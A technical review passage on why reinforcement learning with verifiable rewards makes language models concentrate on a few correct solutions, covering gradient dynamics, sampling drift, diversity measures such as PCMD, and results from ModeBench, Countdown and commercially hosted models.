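Variety has no value when the user wants one answer and the checker tests everything the user cares about. Someone who needs a divisor of 91 gains nothing from a program that sometimes returns 7 and sometimes 13, and a predictable program is easier to debug. A policy with limited flexibility may also be more reliable if it specialises. Kruszewski and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in models trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language with an automatic proof checker. Models whose proofs drew on a wider range of existing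 theorems tended to have higher pass@256 but lower pass@1. This is a correlation across training settings, so it doesn't show that variety itself lowered pass@1.

Lochab and colleagues make two arguments for the uniform spread. The first is that it is more robust. Suppose an adversary chooses s of the m accepted outputs to stop working after training. The uniform policy keeps a success rate of 1 − s/m, and every other policy can do worse. The uniform policy loses this advantage if the s outputs are chosen at random, because every policy that writes only accepted outputs then keeps 1 − s/m on average, even one that always writes the same output. Variety still helps a user who can try again. If one of three accepted outputs stops working at random, eight attempts with the single-output policy succeed with probability 2/3, while eight attempts with the uniform policy almost always include a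 success.

The second argument uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, to break the tie between policies that produce only accepted outputs. Adding τ times the entropy to the expected reward makes the optimal probability of each output y proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), which is the same for all accepted outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula shows that rejected outputs always have some probability, which reaches zero only in the limit as τ goes to zero, whereas Lochab and colleagues state that it is zero once τ is small enough. The difference matters for text because so many outputs are rejected. If one output in 10^50 is correct, τ has to be below about 0.009 for even half the probability to fall on correct outputs. Lochab and colleagues' own method avoids this problem by measuring uniformity only within the accepted set. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level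 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reaches a uniform target by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that received it.

Scientific search is a more practical reason for spreading probability across the correct outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues point to drug discovery, where researchers want many different promising molecules from a limited number of expensive tests, and to science in general, where several hypotheses may fit the same evidence. The filtered model works well for this if the base model is fairly balanced, as in the table. If the base model's correct outputs were split 98%, 1% and 1%, three samples from the filtered model would contain 1.06 distinct outputs on average, compared with 2.11 from the uniform policy.

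Spreading probability uniformly over accepted outputs requires deciding what counts as one output. The number of possible texts multiplies with each added token, so most of the accepted texts for a mathematics problem are as long as the limit allows. If the checker reads only the last 300 characters, a uniform policy over accepted texts would almost always write thousands of random tokens followed by the right answer. Counting distinct solutions avoids this, but the result then depends on how texts are grouped into solutions. If one solution has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, a uniform spread over wordings gives the first solution 99% of the probability, compared with 50% under a uniform spread over solutions.

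The filtered model needs no rule for grouping wordings into solutions, because a solution's share is the sum of its wordings' shares however anyone groups them. It also keeps the base model's preference for ordinary, readable text over accepted gibberish, a preference the checker cannot supply. For the same reason, a good solution stays rare if the base model seldom writes it.

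## Why does training settle on a few accepted outputs?

Training often ends on one or two accepted outputs because of how the policy is updated. Ordinary gradient steps favour whichever accepted output is already most likely, and sampling in small groups makes some outputs more likely by chance. Without a penalty, the objective does not favour this result, since every policy that produces only accepted outputs earns the same expected reward.

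### How a lead grows

Take a policy with one adjustable score zᵢ per output, as in the 1,000-output example, where the gradient of p with respect to zᵢ is πᵢ(rᵢ − p). If training follows this gradient in very small steps, an accepted output's score rises at the rate πᵢ(1 − p). The log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is the difference between their scores, so for two accepted outputs

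d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (1 − p)(π₁ − π₂)

The right-hand side is positive whenever output 1 is ahead, because output 1 appears in more samples and each appearance adds the same amount to its score.

Suppose the only accepted outputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so p = 0.4. The log ratio of their probabilities then grows at the rate 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One step of size 1 adds 0.18 to the first output's score and 0.06 to the second's, which raises the ratio from 3 to 3.38. If very many rejected outputs share the other 60%, their scores barely change, and the new probabilities of the accepted outputs are 0.337 and 0.0997. The success rate rises by almost four percentage points, entirely because the output that was already more likely gains probability.

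The factor 1 − p weakens the pull as the policy improves. At p = 0.99, with the ratio still at 3, the rate would be only 0.005. But p also rises very slowly by then, so the small pull acts for a long time. When the rejected outputs are numerous and individually rare, the equation implies that (1 − p)(1/π₂ − 1/π₁) stays constant throughout training for any two accepted outputs. The table applies this to the example.

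| Success rate, p | Ratio of first to second | Probability of the second | Its probability if the ratio had stayed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.084 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.047 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.024 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 396 | 0.002 | 0.248 |

The second output ends up far less likely than it was at the start, even though the checker accepts it. A low initial success rate makes this worse because the gap between the two outputs has longer to grow. If two accepted outputs start with a combined probability of 0.01 and one is 10% more likely than the other, it will be about 170 times as likely by the time their combined probability reaches 0.9.

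GRPO and MaxRL multiply the gradient for a prompt by a weight that depends on p. This weight is the same for all of the prompt's outputs, so it changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path itself. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding equations for GRPO with any number of accepted outputs. An output's share of the accepted probability grows if it exceeds the sum of all the squared shares, and shrinks otherwise, so the output that starts with the largest share eventually holds all of the accepted probability. Clipping does not change this when the steps are small. Among the rejected outputs, by contrast, the most likely ones lose probability fastest, so the remaining errors become more varied.

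### A different update rule removes the pull

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the scores move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probability distribution changes. For this policy, that amounts to dividing each score's gradient by the output's probability, which gives

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − p

With the natural gradient, all accepted scores rise at the same rate, 1 − p. In the example, a step of size 0.2 adds 0.12 to both accepted scores, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3. After time t, each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(t · r). This distribution is the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/t, and it approaches the filtered model as t grows.

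Two analyses of GRPO reach opposite conclusions because they assume different update rules. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, assume a natural-gradient flow and find that GRPO leaves the proportions among accepted outputs unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Rad and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on the scores and find that one accepted output comes to dominate the others. They also show that penalizing movement away from the current policy at each step gives the natural-gradient equations.

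Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar contrast GRPO with STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own accepted outputs. In their analysis, the leading output takes over under STaR even without noise. This difference probably comes from how they model the two methods. In expectation, a small fine-tuning step on accepted samples moves along ∇p/p, the same direction as GRPO's step, so the two methods should treat accepted outputs alike under the same update rule.

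Common optimizers lie between the two rules. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If each output had its own score and the gradients were exact, Adam would raise all accepted scores at nearly the same rate, which would largely remove the pull toward a few outputs.

### Luck in small groups

The equations so far describe averages over unlimited samples. In an actual GRPO group, the advantages add up to zero, so an accepted output's score changes by the product of the step size, its advantage, and its number of appearances in the group. The score of an output that does not appear does not change.

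Suppose two accepted outputs are equally likely and four of the eight samples in a group pass, which gives each passing sample an advantage of 1. The passing samples split evenly between the two outputs only 37.5% of the time. They split three to one 50% of the time and four to zero 12.5% of the time. With a step size of 0.1 per appearance, a three-to-one split changes the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities from 1 to 1.22. The ordinary gradient then tends to widen that lead.

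Population geneticists call a similar process genetic drift. In a small population, the frequency of a gene variant changes randomly between generations even if the variant has no effect on survival, because each generation is a limited sample of the last. Eventually one variant replaces the others, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its initial frequency. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives a noise term for a simple policy-gradient learner. The term has the same x(1 − x) form as the one in the geneticist Motoo Kimura's equation, where x is the frequency of one option. The square of the learning rate replaces one over the population size, so larger steps act like a smaller population.

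Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive an equation of this kind for the natural gradient, with noise that shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In their model, GRPO preserves the ratios between the probabilities of accepted outputs on average, but nothing restores these ratios after a chance deviation, so the policy drifts until only one accepted output or a small subset remains. The match with genetics is looser for ordinary gradient steps on scores. With these steps, sampling a rare output once multiplies its probability by a fixed factor, which is a very small absolute change, and the probability never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of steps.

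Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that training can collapse onto a single good output. Their policy has one score for each of several equally good outputs and one for a single bad output. With small enough steps and no penalty, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO converge with probability 1 to one good output, even if the good outputs start out equally likely. This happens because the expected update never favours a less likely good output over the most likely one, and random variation in the updates lowers, on average, the less likely output's odds relative to the most likely one.

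The theorem gives no time scale. Under GRPO, the last stage could take a very long time, because once p is close to 1, all outputs pass in nearly every group, and such groups produce no update. REINFORCE without a baseline continues to reinforce whatever it samples, so random variation in sampling can keep narrowing the policy even after every output is correct. Dang and colleagues also show that if REINFORCE with a penalty converges, the good outputs keep their initial proportions, as in the filtered model.

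### A four-step account and a toy test

Lochab and colleagues combine the two causes in a cycle:

1. Outputs with higher probability appear more often in a group, and even equally likely outputs usually appear an unequal number of times.
2. All accepted outputs have the same advantage, so the total push on each is proportional to its number of appearances.
3. The larger push raises the leader's probability, which gives it more appearances in later groups.
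4. Once a solution's probability is far below one over the group size, it almost never appears and so gets almost no reinforcement.

The test used a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps. It covered three starting ratios among the correct outputs, with five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio | Which output won in the five runs | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
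|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initial leader, every time | about 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initial leader, every time | about 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | the first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one | not stated, but every run collapsed |

An entropy of 32% means the leading output has about 91% of the total probability of correct outputs, if the other two split the rest evenly. The success rate stayed high in all the runs. When the three outputs started equal, the exact gradient would have kept them equal, so any differences between them came from luck. An initial lead strongly influenced the outcome in the runs with unequal starts, even when it was only 25% over the runner-up.

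Lochab and colleagues' formula for the expected change in the log ratio per step is

η · A⁺ · G · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size, G the group size and A⁺ the advantage of an accepted output. It agrees with the exact equation about which output gains, but it treats A⁺ as a constant. In GRPO, A⁺ falls as more of the group passes. Averaging over groups replaces A⁺ with the average standard deviation of a group's rewards divided by p. For groups of eight, this factor is 1.13 at p = 0.4 and 0.026 at p = 0.99. A formula that kept the large-group value for p = 0.4, which is 1.22, would overstate the pull at p = 0.99 about 47 times. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the drift accelerates as the gap widens. That can happen early in training, but the shrinking advantage eventually slows it.

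The fourth step also needs qualification. Lochab and colleagues argue that a solution missing from the group loses probability because the scores of other accepted outputs rise. But training also lowers the scores of rejected outputs in the group. If those outputs were much more likely than the accepted ones in the group, the missing solution gains probability. It tends to lose probability later in training, when accepted outputs hold most of it. Even then, the loss isn't strictly irreversible. A solution with probability 0.001 still appears in about one in 125 groups of eight outputs, and training can then reinforce it if the group also contains a rejected output.

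The process has been compared to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour means adding more balls of that colour. In the standard urn, each addition changes the mix less as the urn fills, and the colours settle at random proportions without any of them disappearing. GRPO has stronger feedback than the urn and collapses onto one output.

### Does expected reward itself cause collapse?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the ratio equation for any rewards. The log ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate π₁a₁ − π₂a₂, where a is an output's reward minus the policy's average reward. When both outputs are accepted, a is 1 − p for each, which gives the equation above. The paper concludes that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

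That conclusion is too strong, because the proof assumes ordinary gradient steps on softmax scores. The natural gradient maximises the same expected reward without changing the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted outputs. The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, as it does under the natural gradient. That difference is zero for two accepted outputs, so this version predicts no collapse.

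Regularisation can also change the outcome. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, an entropy bonus adds a term that shrinks every log ratio in proportion to its size. The theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* excludes such terms because it requires the objective to be expected reward alone. The paper's explanation of the feedback also allows the advantage to stay constant as the leading output's probability grows, but with a checker the advantage falls to zero as p approaches 1. The paper is right that the pull under ordinary gradients comes from multiplying each output's update by its own probability. Its remedy, inverse probability scaling, cancels that factor.

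### The effect of having more accepted outputs

At a given success rate, the more accepted outputs there are, the less often each is sampled and the more groups it is absent from. Suppose the policy stays fixed with a success rate of p = 0.5, and each group has eight samples. With ten equally likely solutions, each appears about 40 times in 100 groups, give or take 6. With a hundred, each appears about 4 times, give or take 2, and about two never appear. Reinforcement is therefore much less even in relative terms when there are more solutions, although their scores spread apart more slowly in absolute terms because each solution gets fewer updates.

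Training's systematic pull toward the more probable of several nearly equal solutions is also weaker when there are more of them, because the gaps between their probabilities are smaller. Rad and colleagues find that these imbalances grow at a rate inversely proportional to the number of correct solutions, after adjusting the time scale for p. But the success rate also rises more slowly when there are more solutions, so the policy isn't necessarily more varied when it reaches a given p.

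In the 1,000-output example, a larger accepted set makes training concentrate less on a few outputs because it also raises the initial success rate, p. If training starts from a nearly uniform policy and follows the exact gradient until p reaches 0.9, a small difference in log probability between two accepted outputs grows by a factor of about 830 with ten accepted outputs, 52 with 100, and 3 with 500. These factors apply while the differences remain small, and they leave out sampling noise.

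### What carries over to large networks

A language model has no separate score for each output. Changing its parameters to make one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The exact equation then becomes

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = sum over y of π(y)(r(y) − p) · [k(1,y) − k(2,y)]

where k(a,b) is the inner product of the two outputs' ∇log π, and measures how much an update to one affects the other. With a separate score for each output, this reduces to the earlier formula. In general, however, the leader can lose ground.

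Suppose the two accepted outputs again have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a single rejected output has the other 0.6. Each output's score now depends on a set of shared features, and only the leader and the rejected output overlap, perhaps because they begin with the same steps. If all the feature vectors have length 1 and that overlap is 0.6, the leader's score changes relative to the other accepted output's at a rate of 0.18 − 0.06 − 0.24 × 0.6 = −0.024. The leader gains 0.12 more than the other accepted output because it appears more often, but it loses 0.144 when training pushes the rejected output down, so its lead shrinks.

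Sharing parameters between outputs can also make training favor some correct outputs when separate scores would not. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tests GRPO on a grid where 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO ended up choosing the first goal nearly every time, even though it used an entropy bonus and found both goals early in training. If each of the 42 paths had its own score and all started equally likely, the exact gradient would keep them equally likely, and the first goal's share would stay at 83%. But the policy chooses a direction at each position, so reinforcing one path also strengthens others that make the same moves. The first goal benefits more from this because more paths lead to it.

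For the same reason, it matters whether each solution or each wording is treated as having its own score. Rad and colleagues assign one score to each distinct solution, and Lochab and colleagues similarly group outputs that share a reasoning strategy. If each wording had its own score, a solution with probability 0.3 spread evenly over 1,000 wordings would lose ground to a solution with probability 0.1 in a single wording. Treating a solution as one unit is therefore reasonable only if the network's updates carry over well between wordings of the same solution.

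Updates on one prompt can also change the model's outputs on other prompts. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes policy collapse to this coupling between tasks, but it studies training that rewards answers for matching the majority of the model's own answers instead of using a checker.

Two of the causes hold for any network: expected reward is the same however probability is divided among the accepted outputs, and a small group of samples directly reinforces only the solutions it contains. The probabilities of missing solutions can still rise or fall through shared parameters. The tendency for the most probable accepted output to gain probability is less certain, because it depends on the optimizer and on what the outputs share. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is hard to observe directly in large language models, where nobody can list the probabilities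 of all the outputs.

The experiments described earlier are consistent with both the pull and the luck. Dymetman's policies collapsed even though the gradients were computed exactly, so sampling noise cannot have caused that collapse. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the answers 1 and 2, the pull would explain why most runs settled on the answer the base model was more likely to give, and early luck could plausibly explain why some settled on the other.

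## How much variety is lost when the accepted outputs can be counted?

On some tasks, a program can identify which solution each accepted output uses, so researchers can count the distinct solutions a language model produces before and after training.

The ModeBench benchmark, which includes the divisor and equation tasks, covers five kinds of problem. Its checker returns either a failure or a label for the solution that the output reached. During training, the model receives only the pass/fail verdict, and the label is used for measurement.

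| Task | What the model writes | What makes two solutions distinct | Known solutions per problem, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices, with no edge joining two of the same colour | Any difference in the colours | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | An expression that equals a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 (2–8) |
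| Python | A function that returns divisors of four numbers | Different return values | 229 (16–1,512) |
| Equation | A sequence of operations that isolates x | Different intermediate equations | 5 |
| Pantry | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 (8–40) |

The counts are for the easiest of five levels. Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level. The prompts call for a final answer with no explanation, so the training results cover short answers rather than long chains of reasoning.

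### The chance that two accepted outputs differ

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose a measure of variety that, unlike distinct@k, does not depend on the success rate. If q_c is the share of the accepted probability that belongs to solution c, two accepted outputs both reach c with probability q_c². Adding over the solutions gives the chance that the two match, and subtracting from one gives the chance that they differ:

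PCMD = 1 − sum over c of q_c²

PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. In the earlier example with six solutions, training raised the success rate from 0.2 to 1, but the correct outputs went from being evenly spread across the solutions to 90% on one and 2% on each of the others. Distinct@8 rose from 1.4 to 1.7, while PCMD fell from 0.83 to 0.19. The number of equally likely solutions that would give the same PCMD is 1/(1 − PCMD), which was 6 before training and 1.2 after.

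The highest possible PCMD with m solutions is 1 − 1/m, or 0.5 for two solutions and 0.83 for six, so values from tasks with different numbers of solutions are not directly comparable. Rare solutions also have little effect on PCMD. If one solution has 90% of the probability, spreading the other 10% over a hundred solutions instead of five raises PCMD only from 0.188 to 0.190.

D'Aliberti and colleagues estimate PCMD from a sample as the fraction of pairs of accepted outputs that reach different solutions. If six of eight accepted outputs reach one solution and two reach another, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, and the estimate is 0.43. The average includes only prompts with at least two accepted outputs. Training changes which prompts qualify, so a change in the average can partly reflect a change in the prompts included.

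### ModeBench before and after training

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on each task separately with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Each combination of method and task had five runs with different random seeds, and each run used 16 outputs per prompt and eight passes through the training problems. PCMD on the test problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

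d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a smaller model lost almost all its variety. They counted how many distinct solutions eight outputs contained beyond the first. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, this number fell by 98–99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 42–72% in models with 1 and 3 billion. On the pantry task, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's PCMD fell from about 0.91, equivalent to 11 equally likely ingredient sets, to zero after Dr. GRPO. On the Python task, eight outputs from this model contained an average of 7.99 different texts before training and 1.00 at the end, so the wording had stopped varying too.

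Falling accuracy does not explain these losses, because the average success rate under Dr. GRPO rose in all 15 combinations of model and task. The changing set of eligible prompts does not explain them either. On graph colouring and the pantry task, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new outputs per prompt and compared only prompts with at least two accepted outputs both before and after training. PCMD still fell in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs.

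Changing the sampling settings did not restore the variety. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, left the 0.5-billion-parameter model's PCMD at 0.021 or lower on the four tasks where enough outputs passed to measure it. Re:Max, which repeatedly trains on one stored example of each solution found, preserved much more variety.

### Every solution to a Countdown problem

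In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) listed every solution to Countdown problems with three or four numbers. Two independently written solvers produced identical lists for 500 problems. A complete list allows an exact calculation of solution coverage, which is the share of a problem's solutions that appear in a given number of outputs.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization, using one output per prompt and no penalty for diverging from the base model. At several points in training, they sampled 320 outputs for each of 150 test problems.

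| Training step | Success rate (pass@1) | Solution coverage in 320 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.111 |

From step 50 to step 275, the success rate rose 5.6-fold while coverage fell by two thirds. (The paper's text gives the rise over this interval as more than fiftyfold, which fits the rise from step 25 instead.)

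Coverage ended slightly above the base model's level. But fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in the required format, so its low coverage is a poor measure of how varied its correct solutions were. Zhou and Li therefore start the comparison at step 50. Coverage was higher there than at any other point in the table, so this choice makes the fall look as large as possible.

Coverage, like distinct@k, tends to rise with the success rate, but here it fell as the success rate rose. On average, about 16 of the 320 outputs for a problem were accepted at step 50 and 91 at step 275, yet the accepted outputs at step 275 included fewer distinct solutions.

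But the average combines two kinds of loss. The policy solved 58 problems at both steps, 33 only at step 50, and the other 59 at neither.

| Problems | Success rate, step 50 → 275 | Coverage, step 50 → 275 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 solved at both steps | 0.117 → 0.737 | 0.564 → 0.286 |
| 33 solved only at step 50 | 0.027 → 0 | 0.542 → 0 |

The 33 lost problems account for just over half of the fall in average coverage. At step 275 the policy wrote no readable answer to any of them, and none of the 2,048 outputs per problem succeeded. This reflects a loss of ability or formatting rather than narrowing among correct solutions. The 58 problems measure narrowing more cleanly, and their coverage halved while their success rate rose sixfold. A problem with only one solution keeps a coverage of 1 as long as the policy solves it, so this fall comes entirely from problems with several solutions.

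The result does not depend much on the rule for counting solutions. Zhou and Li also grouped solutions by features such as the first pair of numbers combined or the sequence of operators. Across six groupings, coverage on the full 150 problems fell by 53% to 68%. Zhou and Li found the same pattern in a public series of GRPO checkpoints that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On 135 problems, the success rate rose from 0.121 to 0.429 between steps 25 and 450, while coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

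### Starting a solution and carrying it out

A policy can stop producing a solution because it no longer begins it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li separate the two by the solution's opening, meaning its first number and operator. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, the opening "4 ×" can lead to 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or to 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. For any opening,

P(solving through it) = P(choosing it) × P(reaching a solution after it)

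To measure the second factor, they supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had the policy generate the rest. The table gives the share of outputs that reached a valid solution with the chosen opening.

| Text supplied | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| First number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 |
| Completed first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 |

About 7% of all possible continuations from these openings reach the target, so the final policy did much better than random arithmetic. During training, the policy also got better at reaching the target from a supplied opening, even though its own choice of openings narrowed.

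The twelvefold rise from 0.018 to 0.212 probably overstates the role of the opening. Without an opening, the final policy found a valid solution only 6% of the time in this test, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling. The test's wording seems to have hampered the policy, and supplying an opening may have partly offset this. The GRPO checkpoints did not have this problem. At step 450, supplying the opening raised the rate of valid solutions that used it from 0.104 to 0.188, but lowered the rate of valid solutions of any kind from 0.434 to 0.354.

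An unused opening is more likely to lead to a solution if the policy used to choose it. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the policy had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never chose in 320 outputs at step 275. When the policy was given these openings, it reached a solution 53% of the time at step 275, compared with 48% at step 50. A broader set of 276 openings from other problems, which the final policy also never chose, led to a solution only 9% of the time.

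In a second test, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by the solver and computed how likely the policy was to write each one at steps 25 and 275. The log probability fell by 4.50 per token in the opening, which runs up to the first operator, and by 0.28 per token afterwards. Because the opening is only about two tokens long and the remainder about eleven, the total falls were 8.5 and 3.1. The opening therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the loss, but the remainder still became about 20 times less likely. Some of the fall may reflect a change in phrasing, since the final GRPO checkpoint gave tokens in the solver's openings a typical probability of about one in three million. The policy might still use the same openings but word them differently.

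The split also adds a cause of narrowing that is absent when outputs are equally rewarded, because openings can differ in success rate. Let q be the probability of an opening and μ the success rate after it. If each opening has its own score, the gradient for that score is q(μ − μ̄), where μ̄ is the average success rate over all openings. This is the formula πᵢ(rᵢ − p) with a fractional reward. Suppose the policy chooses one opening 60% of the time and succeeds after it 50% of the time, and chooses another 40% of the time and succeeds after it 30% of the time. The average is 0.42, so the gradients are +0.048 and −0.048. Training moves away from the second opening even though it often leads to correct outputs, and here the narrowing raises the success rate. The data are only weak evidence of such a preference. Openings that the policy kept using led to a solution 66% of the time at step 275,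 against 53% for the 28 abandoned ones, but with so few openings the gap could be chance.

### Training that kept more variety

Supervised fine-tuning on the same task kept far more solutions when the training data contained several per problem. Zhou and Li trained the base model of the GRPO series on solver-written solutions to other problems, and selected solutions that covered different openings.

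| Training | Success rate | Solution coverage in 320 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.268 |
| Supervised, 1 solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.471 |
| Supervised, up to 2 | 0.221 | 0.551 |
| Supervised, up to 4 | 0.333 | 0.709 |
| Supervised, up to 8 | 0.293 | 0.766 |

The supervised model trained on one solution per problem scores almost the same as the early GRPO checkpoint on both measures. The advantage of supervised training appears when the examples include several solutions per problem, which requires a solver or another source to supply them. None of the supervised models matched the final GRPO checkpoint's success rate, so the table does not show how much variety supervised training would keep at that success rate.

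Starting with more varied outputs did not prevent the loss of variety. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps, its output entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. They interpret this as renewed narrowing, although entropy does not measure the number of solutions. Blending early and late weights in some of the network's layers recovered part of the coverage lost in the first training run.

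The other contrary case is OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and finally with RLVR. Its evaluation used six mathematics benchmarks on which nobody can list all the solutions, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each output, which is higher when outputs begin in more varied ways.

| Model | Success rate | Entropy of first calculation |
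|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.379 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3 after worked examples | 0.447 | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 after preference training | 0.508 | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 1.14 |

RLVR lowered the entropy by 30% in Qwen and by 10% in OLMo-3, while raising the success rate by similar amounts. One problem is to find how many cookies a baker made last year, given how many he has now. Ten of the Qwen base model's 59 correct outputs worked backwards from the final number. After RLVR, none of Qwen's 64 outputs did, but six of the final OLMo-3 model's 64 still did.

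This entropy includes incorrect outputs, so it can fall simply because a model makes fewer kinds of mistake. The two models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot show that the stages themselves preserved the variety. In a third case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had first learned from a stronger model's outputs. Reinforcement learning then raised its entropy slightly on one benchmark and lowered it slightly on another, while accuracy rose on both. These cases suggest that the loss depends heavily on the starting model and the training recipe.

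### How varied are frontier models?

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave the first three levels of ModeBench to seven commercially hosted models. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 equally likely solutions. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight outputs for the same graph contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Two accepted outputs matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% for a uniform choice.

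Sampling many more outputs increased variety only a little. With 512 outputs per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.7 to 2.6 colourings, depending on the level. On the pantry task, it found 4.9 to 6.9 ingredient sets out of about 16 or 17 known solutions. On the two harder levels of the equation task, it found about one route out of at least five. A solution that never appears in 512 independent outputs probably has less than a 0.6% chance of appearing in any one output.

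The prompt caused some of this concentration. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of operations from the harder equation problems, the number of distinct routes in eight accepted outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by almost 0.9. Turning off explicit reasoning had no consistent effect on variety. PCMD more than doubled for Grok 4.3 but fell by a third for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used only finished models, so they cannot show how much of the concentration came from RLVR and how much from other training.

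Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) compared models with people in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave human participants 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions each, and gave each puzzle to three models 100 times. They measured variety as the entropy of the correct answers divided by its maximum, so 0 means the correct answers were all the same solution and 1 means they were spread evenly across the solutions.

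| Puzzles | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average of five kinds | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The human figures pool answers from many people, while each model column comes from one model answering repeatedly. One person given the same Sudoku a hundred times might also keep choosing the same cell. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what happens when many people rely on one model than of whether a model is more repetitive than an individual.

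*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also often reuse a single strategy when asked repeatedly for a proof. In its tests on Fermat's little theorem, two Gemini models consistently used induction, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o preferred Euler's theorem.

### Does the loss depend on the number of solutions?

Neither d'Aliberti and colleagues nor Zhou and Li test the prediction that imbalances grow more slowly when there are more correct solutions, because neither group breaks down its results by the number of solutions per problem. The average number of solutions ranges from 4.5 to 229 across ModeBench's tasks, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of that number. Zhou and Li have the complete list of solutions for every problem but report only averages over problems.

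The closest evidence comes from tests of fully trained models. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four open-weight models puzzles in which five items each take a different value. Each puzzle had exactly two, four or six solutions. They asked for a solution to each puzzle 32 times and recorded the most common valid answer's share of all valid answers.

| Solutions per puzzle | Share of the most common solution | Share expected from uniform choice |
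|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–88% | 57% |
| 6 | 58–72% | 26% |

With two solutions, the more common one's expected share under uniform sampling is above 50%, because one usually comes out ahead by chance in 32 draws. With six solutions, the most common one had a smaller share, but it exceeded the share expected under uniform sampling by 31 to 45 percentage points, compared with 21 to 31 for two solutions. This excess did not rise steadily in every model, and the puzzles differed for each number of solutions, so the number of solutions may not be the cause of the increase.

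The models could still produce the solutions they rarely chose. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out every solution but one, the models found the remaining one 95% to 100% of the time on average, however rarely they had given it before. The added facts also make the puzzle easier, so this is a weaker test of the models' ability on the original prompt than supplying an opening in Countdown.

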